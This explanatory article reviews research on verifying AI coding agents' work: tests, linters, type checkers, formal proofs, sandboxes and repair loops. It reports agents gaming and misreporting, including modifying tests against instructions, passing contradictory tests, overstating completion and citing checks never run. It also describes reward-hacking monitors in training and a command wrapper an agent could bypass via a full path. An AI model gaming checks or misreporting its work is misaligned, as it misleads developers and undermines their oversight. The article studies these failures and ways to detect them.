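Reviewers usually judge whether an agent followed an instruction by looking at the code, the test results and the agent's closing message. All three can look right even when the code lacks the property the user asked for. Researchers face a similar problem because their measurements can record a failure as a success.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
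| The code has only the outward signs of the property | A function named `sanitize_email` returns its input unchanged |
| The tests pass without the intended behaviour | The tests check that a user can log in, and the code accepts any password |
| The model reports work or checks that did not happen | The closing message mentions a clean linter run, but the agent never ran the linter |
| A study's measure counts a failure as a success | A scanner finds no weakness in an empty function, so the study counts it as secure |

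### Code that looks finished

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could build other agents to order. In ten of the tasks, the coding agent started with an empty folder and written requirements for a program, such as a tool that translates scientific PDFs. It could test the program on two example cases. The researchers then ran the finished program on six cases the agent had not seen, and a language model graded the results from 0 to 100. Five models attempted all ten tasks. Their 50 programs averaged 11.2, and 20 scored zero.

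The same language model also read each program's source code without running it, and scored qualities such as how well the code covered the requirement. Excluding the weakest builder, Qwen3.6, the programs that scored zero in use averaged 44.2 on this reading, and the others averaged 45.8. The reading scores therefore gave almost no indication of which programs worked at all. Neither average was especially high, so the result doesn't show that the broken code looked excellent. A skilled person reading the same code might do better.

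Most of the failures were obvious when the program ran. Of 270 recorded runs, 157 (58%) failed a basic validity check, nearly all because the program crashed or ran out of time. Other failures were silent. In a separate set of tasks, where coding agents added features to existing products, one program passed every validity check but left four of its five required kinds of output empty.

### Passing tests without doing the task

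Eleven of the programs built from scratch had scored at least 90 on the two example cases by the end of development, but they averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. Good results on visible tests may therefore be weak evidence that a program meets the rest of a requirement.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) directly measures how often models pass tests by violating the request. It takes existing programming tasks and changes their tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test expects 3. Correct code fails such a test, so any pass means the model departed from the description, and the ideal pass rate is zero.

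The team compared several prompts, all of which told the model not to modify the tests. The loosest asked it to follow the description and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if one was wrong, and not to shape the code to fit the tests. The pass rates on impossible tasks were:

| Model and tasks | Looser prompt | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
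| GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short problems | Over 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5, changes to real projects | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, changes to real projects | 55% | 50% |

The fall from 92% to 1% is strong evidence that wording can matter a great deal. The change in wording also seems to have done little harm, because the prompts made no statistically significant difference to the models' results on the original, solvable problems.

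No program can both follow the description and pass the tests, as the loosest prompt asks. That conflict doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the time when another version left out the request to pass the tests. The improvement came with the added sentences about questioning the tests and stopping. This fits Matter's experiments with missing packages, where a prohibition worked best alongside an instruction about what to do instead.

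The same approach achieved much less on real projects. The strict prompt moved GPT-5 by about 7.0 on the short problems but 0.5 on the projects, measured in log-odds, the scale of the gap between two continuations' scores. Testing the prompt only on short problems would therefore greatly overestimate its effect. On one set of project tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder got more than 79% of their passes by modifying the tests, which the prompt explicitly prohibited.

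Letting agents flag a faulty task for a person helped more. When Zhong and colleagues added this option and ended the run once an agent used it, the rate on one set of project tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This remedy combines an instruction with a change to the harness, which has to recognise the flag and stop the run.

The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, addressed the problem in training instead. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team describes a monitor that searches the record of each training run for known shortcuts, such as looking up a published fix, and reduces the reward when it finds one. The team compared models trained with and without it on three sets of repair tasks. The last row below adds the two above it:

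| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Judging by the test results alone, the monitor would seem to have made the model worse. But the figures depend on what the monitor catches. An attempt that uses a shortcut missing from its list counts as clean, and a flagged attempt might have passed without the shortcut. The experiment didn't vary the instructions, so it is evidence about the effect of training, not the wording of instructions.

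Newer models give a mixed picture. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs that had passed their tests. They call a pass "unearned" when the agent did not properly solve the task. They call it a violation only if the record also shows a shortcut or misrepresentation, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection with the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects, they counted a task if at least one passing run contained a violation:

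| Model | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% of 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% of 49 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% of 36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% of 104 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% of 104 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% of 96 |

The recent falls in violations are encouraging, but changes in the models may not be the only cause. The runs came from different set-ups, which may have differed in whether the agent could reach a published solution. The latest models also passed fewer tasks, although this explains little of the drop for Fable 5.1, since Fable 5 had violations in 67% of the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed. Even zero violations out of 96 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

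Language models made these judgements, with only a small human check. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31, and the models' labels matched theirs on all 31. The researchers didn't compare different instructions, so the study can't show whether a stricter prompt would have reduced the high rates.

### Reports that go beyond the work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied how agents describe their work to developers. They started with 1,221 passages that earlier researchers had marked as inaccurate in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims from 297 cases. The records were good enough to classify 339 of the claims, some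 of which belong to more than one category.

| Problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent announced that a database fix would create the missing tables, but its code discarded every SQL command |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 open tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent claimed that a tool omits a message in trial mode, but the user had a trial run that contained it |
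| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8.3%) | The agent placed a fix in a set of changes that had merged an hour before the fix existed |

The team divides these categories into eleven subtypes. The largest, with 110 claims, covers work that the agent called complete when a required part was missing. In another 71 claims, the code failed under a condition that the agent had promised to handle. In 56, the agent treated a real step or a limited check as proof that the whole feature worked. Only 13 claims misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. Agents in this collection mostly exaggerated work they had actually done. For example, one agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had sent its changes to the wrong place.

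These cases can't show how often agents make false claims. The collection includes a false claim only if a user noticed it, objected, and got the agent to admit it. It includes no accurate reports, so a rate can't be calculated. The 69.3% is therefore a share of admitted false claims, and even that share may be distorted, because users can notice a broken feature more easily than a wrong explanation of why it broke.

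To estimate frequency, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked one report from each against the record of the work. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, which the record either contradicted or did not support. The researchers don't present this as a rate for the whole collection. The developers had chosen to log their sessions publicly, and some claims couldn't be settled. Still, the figure is a much better guide to frequency than the admitted cases, and it suggests that false claims are common enough to warrant routine checks.

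In AgentSWE, Wang and colleagues audited the coding agents' final reports more strictly, flagging a report only if it conflicted with the agent's own actions, files or feedback. They did not flag a report just because the program later failed on unseen cases.

| | Building from scratch | Improving an existing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 25 |
| Runs with a final report | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
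| Completion claims that the record contradicted | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Admissions that the record contradicted | 0 | 0 |

The nine contradicted reports make up 15% of all 61 reports and 22.5% of the 40 that claimed completion. The second figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to accept work reported as finished. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both examples, although it had never run that version. The claim could still have been true, but no test result supported it.

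Admissions of failure look more trustworthy than claims of completion. All nine contradictions were among the completion claims, and the chance of that would be about 1.6% if they were distributed at random across the 61 reports. However, an admission also contains less that the record could contradict. For the third set of tasks, the audit covered statements made by the finished products rather than by the coding agents that had built or changed them. In 13 of 33 runs, the product reported an outcome that its own records contradicted.

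### Secure because it does nothing

Researchers testing methods for making code more secure have often measured security on one set of tasks and function on another. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2025) shows how this can mislead. A model wrote a working function that created files but handled file paths insecurely. The researchers then applied CodeGuard+, which adds security advice to the prompt and steers the choice of tokens towards secure code. The new version passes every security test because it contains only the import lines and the first line of the function, which leaves no code to attack.

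Dai and colleagues propose a score that requires both qualities in the same program:

score = s × (eᵖ − 1) / (e − 1)

Here s is 1 if the program has no detected vulnerability and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of functional tests that it passes. When s is 1, the program scores 1 if it passes every test, about 0.38 if it passes half, and 0 if it passes none. When s is 0, it scores 0 no matter how many tests it passes.

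Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, measured how much difference joint scoring makes. They tested three methods on Python tasks whose tests cover both function and security. SVEN and SafeCoder change a model through training, while PromSec repeatedly repairs the code and revises the prompt until a scanner finds nothing. All figures are shares of the outputs the team expected:

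| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure and working according to the tests | Unable to run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

CodeQL must have rated much of the broken code as secure. It flagged only 1.5% of PromSec's outputs, so even if all of those were broken, at least another 58.5% were broken but rated secure. That is at least 59% of the outputs it rated secure. The same calculation gives at least 50% for SVEN and 44% for SafeCoder.

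The paper also reports "consensus" rates of 7.0%, 10.2% and 15.5%, slightly higher than the rates from the tests alone. Under the paper's stated rule they can't be higher, because a program must pass every scanner as well as the same tests. The test-only figures are safer to use.

The security methods may not have caused all the breakage behind these low figures. The underlying models are old, and the comparison doesn't include the same models without the methods. One of the models behind SVEN solved only 14% of a standard set of simple problems on its first attempt without SVEN. The results are much stronger evidence that a scanner alone is not an adequate measure. A scanner can approve a program that handles an attack safely or one that does nothing, and only a functional test can distinguish the two.

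### No intention to deceive is needed

An empty function gets a high security score because of how researchers designed the measure, regardless of what produced the function. Tests have a similar limitation. *The Verification Horizon* describes every such check as a proxy for what a person wants. Training on a proxy makes whatever satisfies it more likely, including code that merely fits the tests if it earns the same reward as code that solves the problem.

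False reports can have an equally ordinary cause. The model writes its closing message token by token, as it does the code, and after a long session of edits and passing tests, "Done" is a likely continuation even if one requirement is still missing. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the many cases in which agents exaggerated real work. A report can also be literally accurate but misleading, as when Codex reported success on tests it had written for its stricter reading of a rules file.

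Luo and colleagues describe an agent that passed a task without meeting its criteria, with no evidence that it did so deliberately. The agent wrote all seven required tests but put them in a new file, although the marking criteria required an existing one. The grader accepted them anyway. Other records do contain evidence of a deliberate shortcut, and the violation rates count only those cases. A developer needs to catch the defect either way, and can do so without knowing what the model intended.

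### Asking the model to confirm

It is tempting to finish a request with "confirm that you followed every instruction". The value of a "yes" depends on how much more often the model says it when the code complies than when it doesn't. Suppose that 80% of programs comply, and that the model says "yes" for 95% of those and for 85% of the rest. Then

P(complies | yes) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) ≈ 0.82

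The model's confirmation raises the probability that the code complies from 80% to 82%. A separate test that passes 95% of compliant programs and only 10% of the others would raise it from 80% to 97%. These numbers are invented, but there is good reason to expect a high rate of mistaken confirmations, because the model is checking its own code with its earlier claims still in its context. If it misread the request while writing the code, it will probably misread it again.

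The closest real evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested two ways of finding false claims in agents' reports. As a baseline, they gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the record of the work behind it, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Their detector, FaithDetector, used the same kinds of input but checked each claim against the record for the problems they had found in the admitted cases.

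| | Baseline question | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 59.7% | 87.0% |
| Alarms that were correct | 78.8% | 90.9% |
| Overall score (macro-F1) | 80.4% | 93.1% |

Macro-F1 combines missed claims and false alarms, and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims. The published rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. The simple question missed roughly 195 of them and FaithDetector missed about 63. Some of FaithDetector's advantage may come from being built around the researchers' own definition of a false claim, since the same team designed it and labelled the reports.

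The simple question was still useful, since 90% of the claims that raised no alarm were faithful, compared with about 80% of all claims. But this was a separate review with access to the full record, and an agent that answers "yes" without reopening the files has less evidence to rely on. The study didn't test whether agents can confirm their own work.

Asking an agent to do more testing may not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues told agents to write extra test cases, run their programs on them and fix what failed. Over three builds, the average score for the PDF translator rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which was within the normal variation between builds. The average for a slide-making tool barely changed, from 29.6 to 31.2. The experiments with security prompts showed that self-review can find real flaws, but some agents noticed a risk and delivered the code anyway.

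Asking an agent for evidence is more useful than asking it for confirmation. The agent can give the command it ran, the output, the version of the code, and anything it hasn't checked. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a 19-millisecond test with a stand-in for the real program, then assured the user that a plugin would start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried it. They suggest that the agent should have reported the limited test and said that nobody had yet checked startup in the real program. They haven't tested whether such reports lead to better decisions. An agent can also misreport a command's output, but the user can rerun the command and compare the results.

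## Checks that can turn a request into a guarantee

A user who reruns a test no longer has to trust an agent's report of the result, but still has to know what a pass means. Each checker tests only certain properties of the code, and a pass gives no assurance about any others. The table starts with the checkers that establish narrow properties with near certainty.

| Checker | What goes in | What an acceptance establishes | What it leaves open |
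|---|---|---|---|
| Formatter or linter | Source text and a list of rules | The text follows the rules | Whether the code works or is secure |
| Type checker | Source text with declared types | No operation receives the wrong kind of value, unless the code uses an escape route | Wrong values of the right kind |
| Constrained decoding | A grammar, applied while the model writes | The finished text fits the grammar | What the code does |
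| Functional and security tests | Running code, chosen inputs and expected results | Those inputs gave those results | All other inputs |
| Static analyser | Source text and known bad patterns | The tool found none of the patterns | Flaws without a pattern |
| Formal proof | Code and a specification | The code meets the specification on every input, under stated assumptions | Whether the specification matches what the user wanted |
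| Limits on running code | A list of permitted actions | Other actions fail, whatever the code tries | Harm through permitted actions |

### Rules about the text

Formatters and linters can be so reliable because they work on the text of a program. Measuring the length of a line, for example, doesn't require knowing what the code does.

Type checkers look for places where code supplies one kind of value, such as a string, and needs another, such as a number. A team can use one to block SQL injection. Since version 3.11, Python has had a type called `LiteralString` for text that a programmer wrote into the source code, as opposed to text that arrives while the program runs. Suppose a team sends all its queries through this function:

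```python
def run_query(conn, sql: LiteralString, values: tuple):
    return conn.execute(sql, values)
```

If the code declares `email` as an ordinary string, a type checker that supports `LiteralString` accepts the parameterised email lookup and rejects the one that pastes the address into the query, without needing an example of an attack. But it also rejects some harmless queries, such as one that takes a table name from a trusted settings file. It doesn't catch code that calls `conn.execute` directly, so the team also needs a linter rule that forbids such calls.

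Before the model randomly draws each token, constrained decoding finds every token that would break a given grammar and sets its score to minus infinity. The softmax formula then gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero. An instruction can't do this because it can only change the gap between two scores by a finite amount. Constrained decoding therefore guarantees that the output follows the grammar, provided the model finishes before it reaches the length limit. However, an ordinary grammar only checks syntax, such as matching brackets, so it allows both email lookups, which are valid Python. Stricter constraints can push a model towards useless code, which may be how CodeGuard+ produced the empty function that passed every security test.

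### Running the code

Tests check behaviour directly, but only for the inputs somebody chose. If a function takes a day of the week and depends on nothing else, seven tests cover every possible input and amount to a proof. The email lookup accepts too many addresses to test them all. A tester has to pick informative ones, such as the injection string and an address with an apostrophe, and trust that the code treats similar addresses the same way.

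A successful attack in a security test is stronger evidence of a flaw than an analyser's warning, because it shows that the flaw is real. A failed attack shows much less, since a different one might succeed. Tests are also less useful when the model has access to them, because it may write code to pass those particular tests.

### Why no checker can settle everything

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits every tool that judges what programs do. If some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

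The email lookup shows why. Let `mystery` be any program that doesn't touch the database, and let `unsafe_lookup` be the version that pastes in the address:

```python
def find_user_by_email(conn, email):
    mystery()
    return unsafe_lookup(conn, email)
```

An attacker can inject SQL if `mystery` eventually finishes, but not if it runs forever, because then the function never reaches the database. A perfect injection detector would therefore reveal whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so a perfect injection detector can't exist.

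Despite the theorem, it is still possible to prove things about particular programs. If `mystery` only counts to ten, for example, it is easy to show that it finishes. A checker can handle many such cases and return "unknown" for the rest. If it rejects the unknown cases, it can avoid accepting any vulnerable code, but it will also reject some safe code. The `LiteralString` rule works this way. This approach suits generated code quite well because a model can easily rewrite rejected code in a form the checker can verify.

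### What static analysers let through

Most static analysers, by contrast, accept code unless they find a known bad pattern, so a clean result doesn't prove the code is safe. They are good at spotting dangerous code, but a missing permission check often leaves no pattern to match, as *SPLASH* points out.

To see what such a filter achieves, take the 23% vulnerability rate that Einstein and colleagues reported on their hard tasks. Suppose that a checker catches 80% of the vulnerable programs and raises no false alarms. Out of 1,000 programs, 230 are vulnerable. The checker rejects 184 of them and misses 46, so it accepts 816 programs in total, and 46 / 816 = 5.6% of those are vulnerable. In general, if v is the share of vulnerable programs and c is the share of them that the checker catches, then

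P(vulnerable | accepted) = v(1 − c) / (1 − vc)

False alarms raise the share of accepted programs that are vulnerable. If the checker also rejects 30% of the secure programs, 585 programs remain, and the same 46 vulnerable ones make up 7.9% of them.

Real analysers can do much worse than 80%. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) scanned code from three models with the analysers Semgrep and Bandit. They then judged the code's security separately, using security tests for SecEvalPlus, real attacks for BaxBench (the test of whole backends), and a language model as judge for RiskyPy. RiskyPy's creators had kept only tasks on which an analyser had flagged a model's solution. The table covers working programs from the strongest model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of insecure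 programs left after discarding every flagged one.

| Benchmark | Insecure before filtering | Flagged | Insecure after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 3.5% | 61.5% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 34.3% | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 89.6% | 27.3% |

On SecEvalPlus, the analysers flagged almost nothing, so the filter had little effect. On BaxBench, they flagged a third of the programs, but flagged programs were no more likely to be exploitable than the others. Filtering helped on RiskyPy, but it discarded nine in ten programs. The RiskyPy figures are rough, because two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 33.

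These benchmarks cover many kinds of weakness. An analyser may still be very good at detecting one kind, such as SQL built by string formatting, and a team can reasonably rely on it for that.

### Proof and the specification gap

A formal proof can cover every input, including any that nobody thought to test. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a precondition, which states what a function may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its result. The verifier turns the code and these conditions into logical formulas. A solver, usually Z3, then looks for a case that breaks the conditions, and the verifier accepts the program only if the solver shows that there is none.

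For a loop, the author must also state a condition that stays true after each step. In a function that finds the largest number in a list, the condition might be that the current answer is at least as large as every number read so far. The verifier checks that this holds at the start and that each step preserves it, which covers lists of any length.

The proof is only as good as the postcondition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a postcondition for the largest number that requires only a result of at least zero. A function that always returns 0 then passes. For the list [5, 3, 7], three possible postconditions allow these results:

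| Postcondition | 0 | 7 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least zero | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |
| The same, and the result is in the list | Ruled out | Allowed | Ruled out |

The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what the user wanted. For example, if the email lookup's postcondition is only that any record returned must have the requested address, a function that always returns nothing satisfies it.

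This gap can make a verification rate almost meaningless. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for HumanEval, a standard set of short problems, using an earlier team's prompt. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition at all. The model was following the prompt's own example, which had none either. For such a program, the verifier still shows that the code finishes and avoids certain errors, but not that the answer is right. The evidence that most answers were probably right came from the benchmark's basic tests, which 92.6% of all the programs passed.

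The team's own system, VCG, is stricter. It accepts a component only if a postcondition refers to a separately written specification, which a model also writes. The team used it to produce programs in the language Rust for two sets of problems:

| | MBPP-Rust | VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified programs | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Verified programs that failed hidden tests | 124 (11.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

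Weak specifications are the obvious explanation for these failures, but faults in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also cause them. A further check on VeriContest examined the specifications more directly by turning each postcondition into a runnable test, trying it on correct and incorrect outputs, and checking the preconditions. Of the 1,316 programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) also passed this check. For many of the others, the code worked but the specification would probably have allowed a wrong program too.

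Models have become much better at writing proofs. DafnyBench tests whether a model can restore the missing proof hints in a program that already has a specification. The best result for a single model rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in a later one, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Starting from a plain-language description is harder. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), five of seven open-weight models produced no verified program for any of 11 problems, while Gemma 4-31B solved six, with up to five tries at each. Some researchers now report how many programs pass the verifier and, separately, how many of those also behave like a reference solution, as *SkillForge* (2026) does.

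If the same model writes both the specification and the code, one misreading can affect both, and the verifier will still accept the code. A person therefore has to read the specification. This can be much easier than reading the code, because the three lines of postconditions above apply equally to a simple loop and to a highly optimised program. The person also has to ban shortcuts such as Dafny's axioms, which are claims the verifier accepts without proof.

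### Limits on what running code may do

Another approach is to restrict what the code can do when it runs, without proving anything about the code itself. A sandbox is an environment that blocks actions, such as reading certain files or using the network, unless they are on a permitted list. The filter in Dhuri's experiment with rules files restricted requests to a service in this way.

For the email lookup, a team can give the application a database account that can read names and addresses but can't change or delete anything. An attacker who injects a command to delete the user table then gets an error. This protection holds for any code the model writes, reviewed or not, as long as the database enforces its permissions correctly. It doesn't stop the attacker from reading another user's record, because the application needs permission to read records. The team also has to know which permissions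 the application needs, because an account with too few will break working features.

### Generate, check, repair, recheck

When a checker rejects a program, a team can return the reason to the model and ask for a new version. The cycle is:

1. The model writes the code.
2. The checkers examine it.
3. If any of them rejects it, the model receives the findings and writes a repair.
4. All the checkers run again, because a repair can break something that worked.
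5. After a fixed number of rounds, the software rejects any code that still fails.

The last step is easy to leave out. If the software returns the final version when its attempts run out, the cycle raises the compliance rate but does not guarantee compliance.

Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code*, tried the cycle on three versions of a web application for managing courses, written in Python, JavaScript and PHP. At the start, the applications passed all 37 functional tests and failed all 26 security tests. For each failed security test, a model received the test and some of the code, explained the fault and wrote a patch. The software then reran that security test and the application's full functional suite. If the patch failed, the model got one more attempt. The table counts the security tests that passed without breaking a functional test:

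| | ChatGPT-5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| After one round | 8 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
| After up to two rounds | 17 of 26 | 20 of 26 |

The feedback may not explain all of this large gain from one extra round. In 32 of the 36 first-round failures, the model had tried to repair the wrong place. In the second round, it could also receive additional files that its first answer had pointed to, and these may have helped as much as the test result. The model also saw the test that decided whether it had succeeded, so a patch might block that attack and leave a similar one open. Testing the patched applications with new attacks would show how often this happened.

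Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, tested a similar cycle on a larger scale. In Reflexion, a model sees its earlier attempts with feedback on each, then tries again. Five open models wrote code for 1,404 prompts in eight languages, and a pattern-based detector supplied the feedback. The average share of programs that the detector accepted rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three rounds. The first round added 6.0 percentage points, the second 1.7 and the third 1.0.

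The study is good evidence that models act on specific feedback and that most of the benefit comes early. It's weaker evidence about security, because the same detector provided both the feedback and the final score. The study also included no functional tests, so a model could improve its score by removing the feature the detector flagged.

### How repetition favours hidden flaws

If software keeps generating programs until a checker accepts one, that program can still have a flaw that the checker misses. Suppose that, on one difficult task, 90% of a model's programs have a flaw that the checker catches, 9% have a flaw that it misses, and 1% are secure. A single attempt usually ends in a rejection, so the user learns that something is wrong. With up to 30 attempts, the software will get an accepted program about 96% of the time, but nine out of ten accepted programs will be vulnerable.

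Feedback can add hidden flaws. In the earlier calculation, the checker rejected 184 of 1,000 programs and missed 46 vulnerable ones. Suppose the model properly repairs 70% of the rejected programs but rewrites the other 30% in a way that hides the flaw from the checker. That adds about 55 hidden flaws to the original 46, so about 10% of the accepted programs are vulnerable. This is still well below the original 23%, but it's nearly twice the 5.6% from discarding the rejected programs.

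Lunghi and colleagues looked for this effect in practice. They compared four methods of passing an analyser's findings to the model, testing each with three models on RiskyPy. In one method, called Steering, Semgrep runs after each line the model writes. When it raises an alert, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The share of working programs with no alerts from the analysers rose significantly in all 12 comparisons. When the team used the separate judge to determine which programs were secure, only 2 of the 12 showed a significant gain.

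The difference may be due to hidden flaws. It may also be that many alerts were false, so removing them did not make the programs safer. For DeepSeek, Steering raised the share of programs that worked and had no alerts from 10.0% to 57.1%, but the share that worked and were secure rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Many secure programs must therefore have had alerts before Steering. A control method in which the model reviewed its own code without an analyser raised the share of working, secure programs to 63.5%, but used about ten times as many tokens as Steering.

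A false alert can also damage the code. The BaxBench tasks require each server to accept connections from other machines, and one Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the setting, despite an instruction in the prompt to prioritize the task. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that attackers could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. Some of the drop in exploitable applications may come from servers that attackers could no longer reach.

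A team can reduce these problems by limiting the number of attempts and using one checker only for the final decision. That checker should work differently from the others. Semgrep and Bandit share rules for several common patterns, so one is a poor independent check on code that has passed the other. A set of attacks that the model hasn't seen would be better.

### Turning a rules file into checks

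Writing checks takes effort, and many teams have already written their rules in plain language. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that uses language models to convert a rules file into programs that check compliance. It first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense alone. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. The system then sorts the rules into groups that need different kinds of check:

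| Kind of rule | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never use `npm run compile` | A wrapper intercepts the command and blocks it |
| Source code | Prefer `async/await` to `then` calls | A program searches the structure of the code |
| Architecture | Files in one folder must go into certain subfolders | A program examines file locations and imports |
| Design principles | Don't use another component's storage keys | A language model reviews the change and issues a warning |

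Developers can read and edit the generated checks before using them. The first three kinds then run as ordinary code, so they give the same answer each time. The fourth depends on a model's judgement, so it only warns.

Sharma tested the system on 300 repair tasks from 12 Python projects under three conditions. In the first, the agent had only the text of the rules file. In the second, another model reviewed the agent's work against the file. In the third, the agent received feedback from ContextCov's checks. With either kind of feedback, the agent had up to five rounds of correction.

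| | Rules text only | Model as reviewer | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Task solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Both | 36.7% | 28.3% | 52.0% |

The last row is the most useful because a team wants code that both works and follows its rules. Feedback from the checks raised the share that did both by 15 percentage points over the written instructions alone, with no sign that the rules hindered the repairs.

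ContextCov's own checks decided what counted as a violation, though, so the agent in the third condition was scored by the same checks that had helped it correct its work. The agent with only the text had no chance to correct its work. When people examined 384 alerts that the checks had raised on the projects' existing code, they judged 82.8% of them correct. The study didn't measure how many real violations the checks missed. The result for the reviewing model is also doubtful. The paper gives identical figures for two assessments of its patches, one by the checks and one by a reviewing model, so one set may be a copying error.

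Even with the checks, 35 of the 300 final patches broke a rule. A team that wants a guarantee has to reject those patches, and the guarantee would cover only the generated checks, which may differ from the rules the team intended. ContextCov deliberately interprets vague rules strictly. For example, "Use pnpm", a tool for installing packages, becomes a check that blocks three rival tools throughout the project, even if the author meant only one folder. The command wrapper is meant to catch accidental violations. An agent would bypass it by giving the real command's full path, because the wrapper works only when the system finds it first. Sharma distinguishes ContextCov from security sandboxes and doesn't intend it to stop a malicious actor.

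### The email lookup, word by word

The original request was for a "clean, readable and safe" function that finds a user by email address. A team can divide it into parts and choose a check for each:

| Word | Part of its meaning | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Consistent layout | Formatter |
| Clean | No unused variables or imports | Linter |
| Clean | A sensible division of work between functions | Human reader |
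| Readable | Short lines and a docstring | Linter |
| Readable | Informative names and useful comments | Human reader |
| Safe | Nobody can inject SQL through the address | `LiteralString` rule, with a security test as a second check |
| Safe | The lookup can't change or delete data | Read-only database account |
| Safe | Only the right people can look up users | Security test, once somebody has decided who they are |

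The word "find" also needs a check. Without one, the function that always returns nothing would pass every automatic check in the table up to the last row. Functional tests that look up a known user, an unknown address and o'brien@example.com would catch that function and the version that deletes apostrophes.

Readability depends most on human judgment. Readers differ, so it cannot be fully specified, and a linter can enforce only the parts that a team has written down. A colleague who knows the project can usually judge the rest in a few seconds for a function of this size, and automatic checks leave more time for this review.

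No one can check the last row of the table until the team decides who may look up users, because the request doesn't specify this and no tool can work it out from the code. If the team decides that only staff may do it, a tester can log in as an ordinary customer, try to open another user's record and check that the application denies access.
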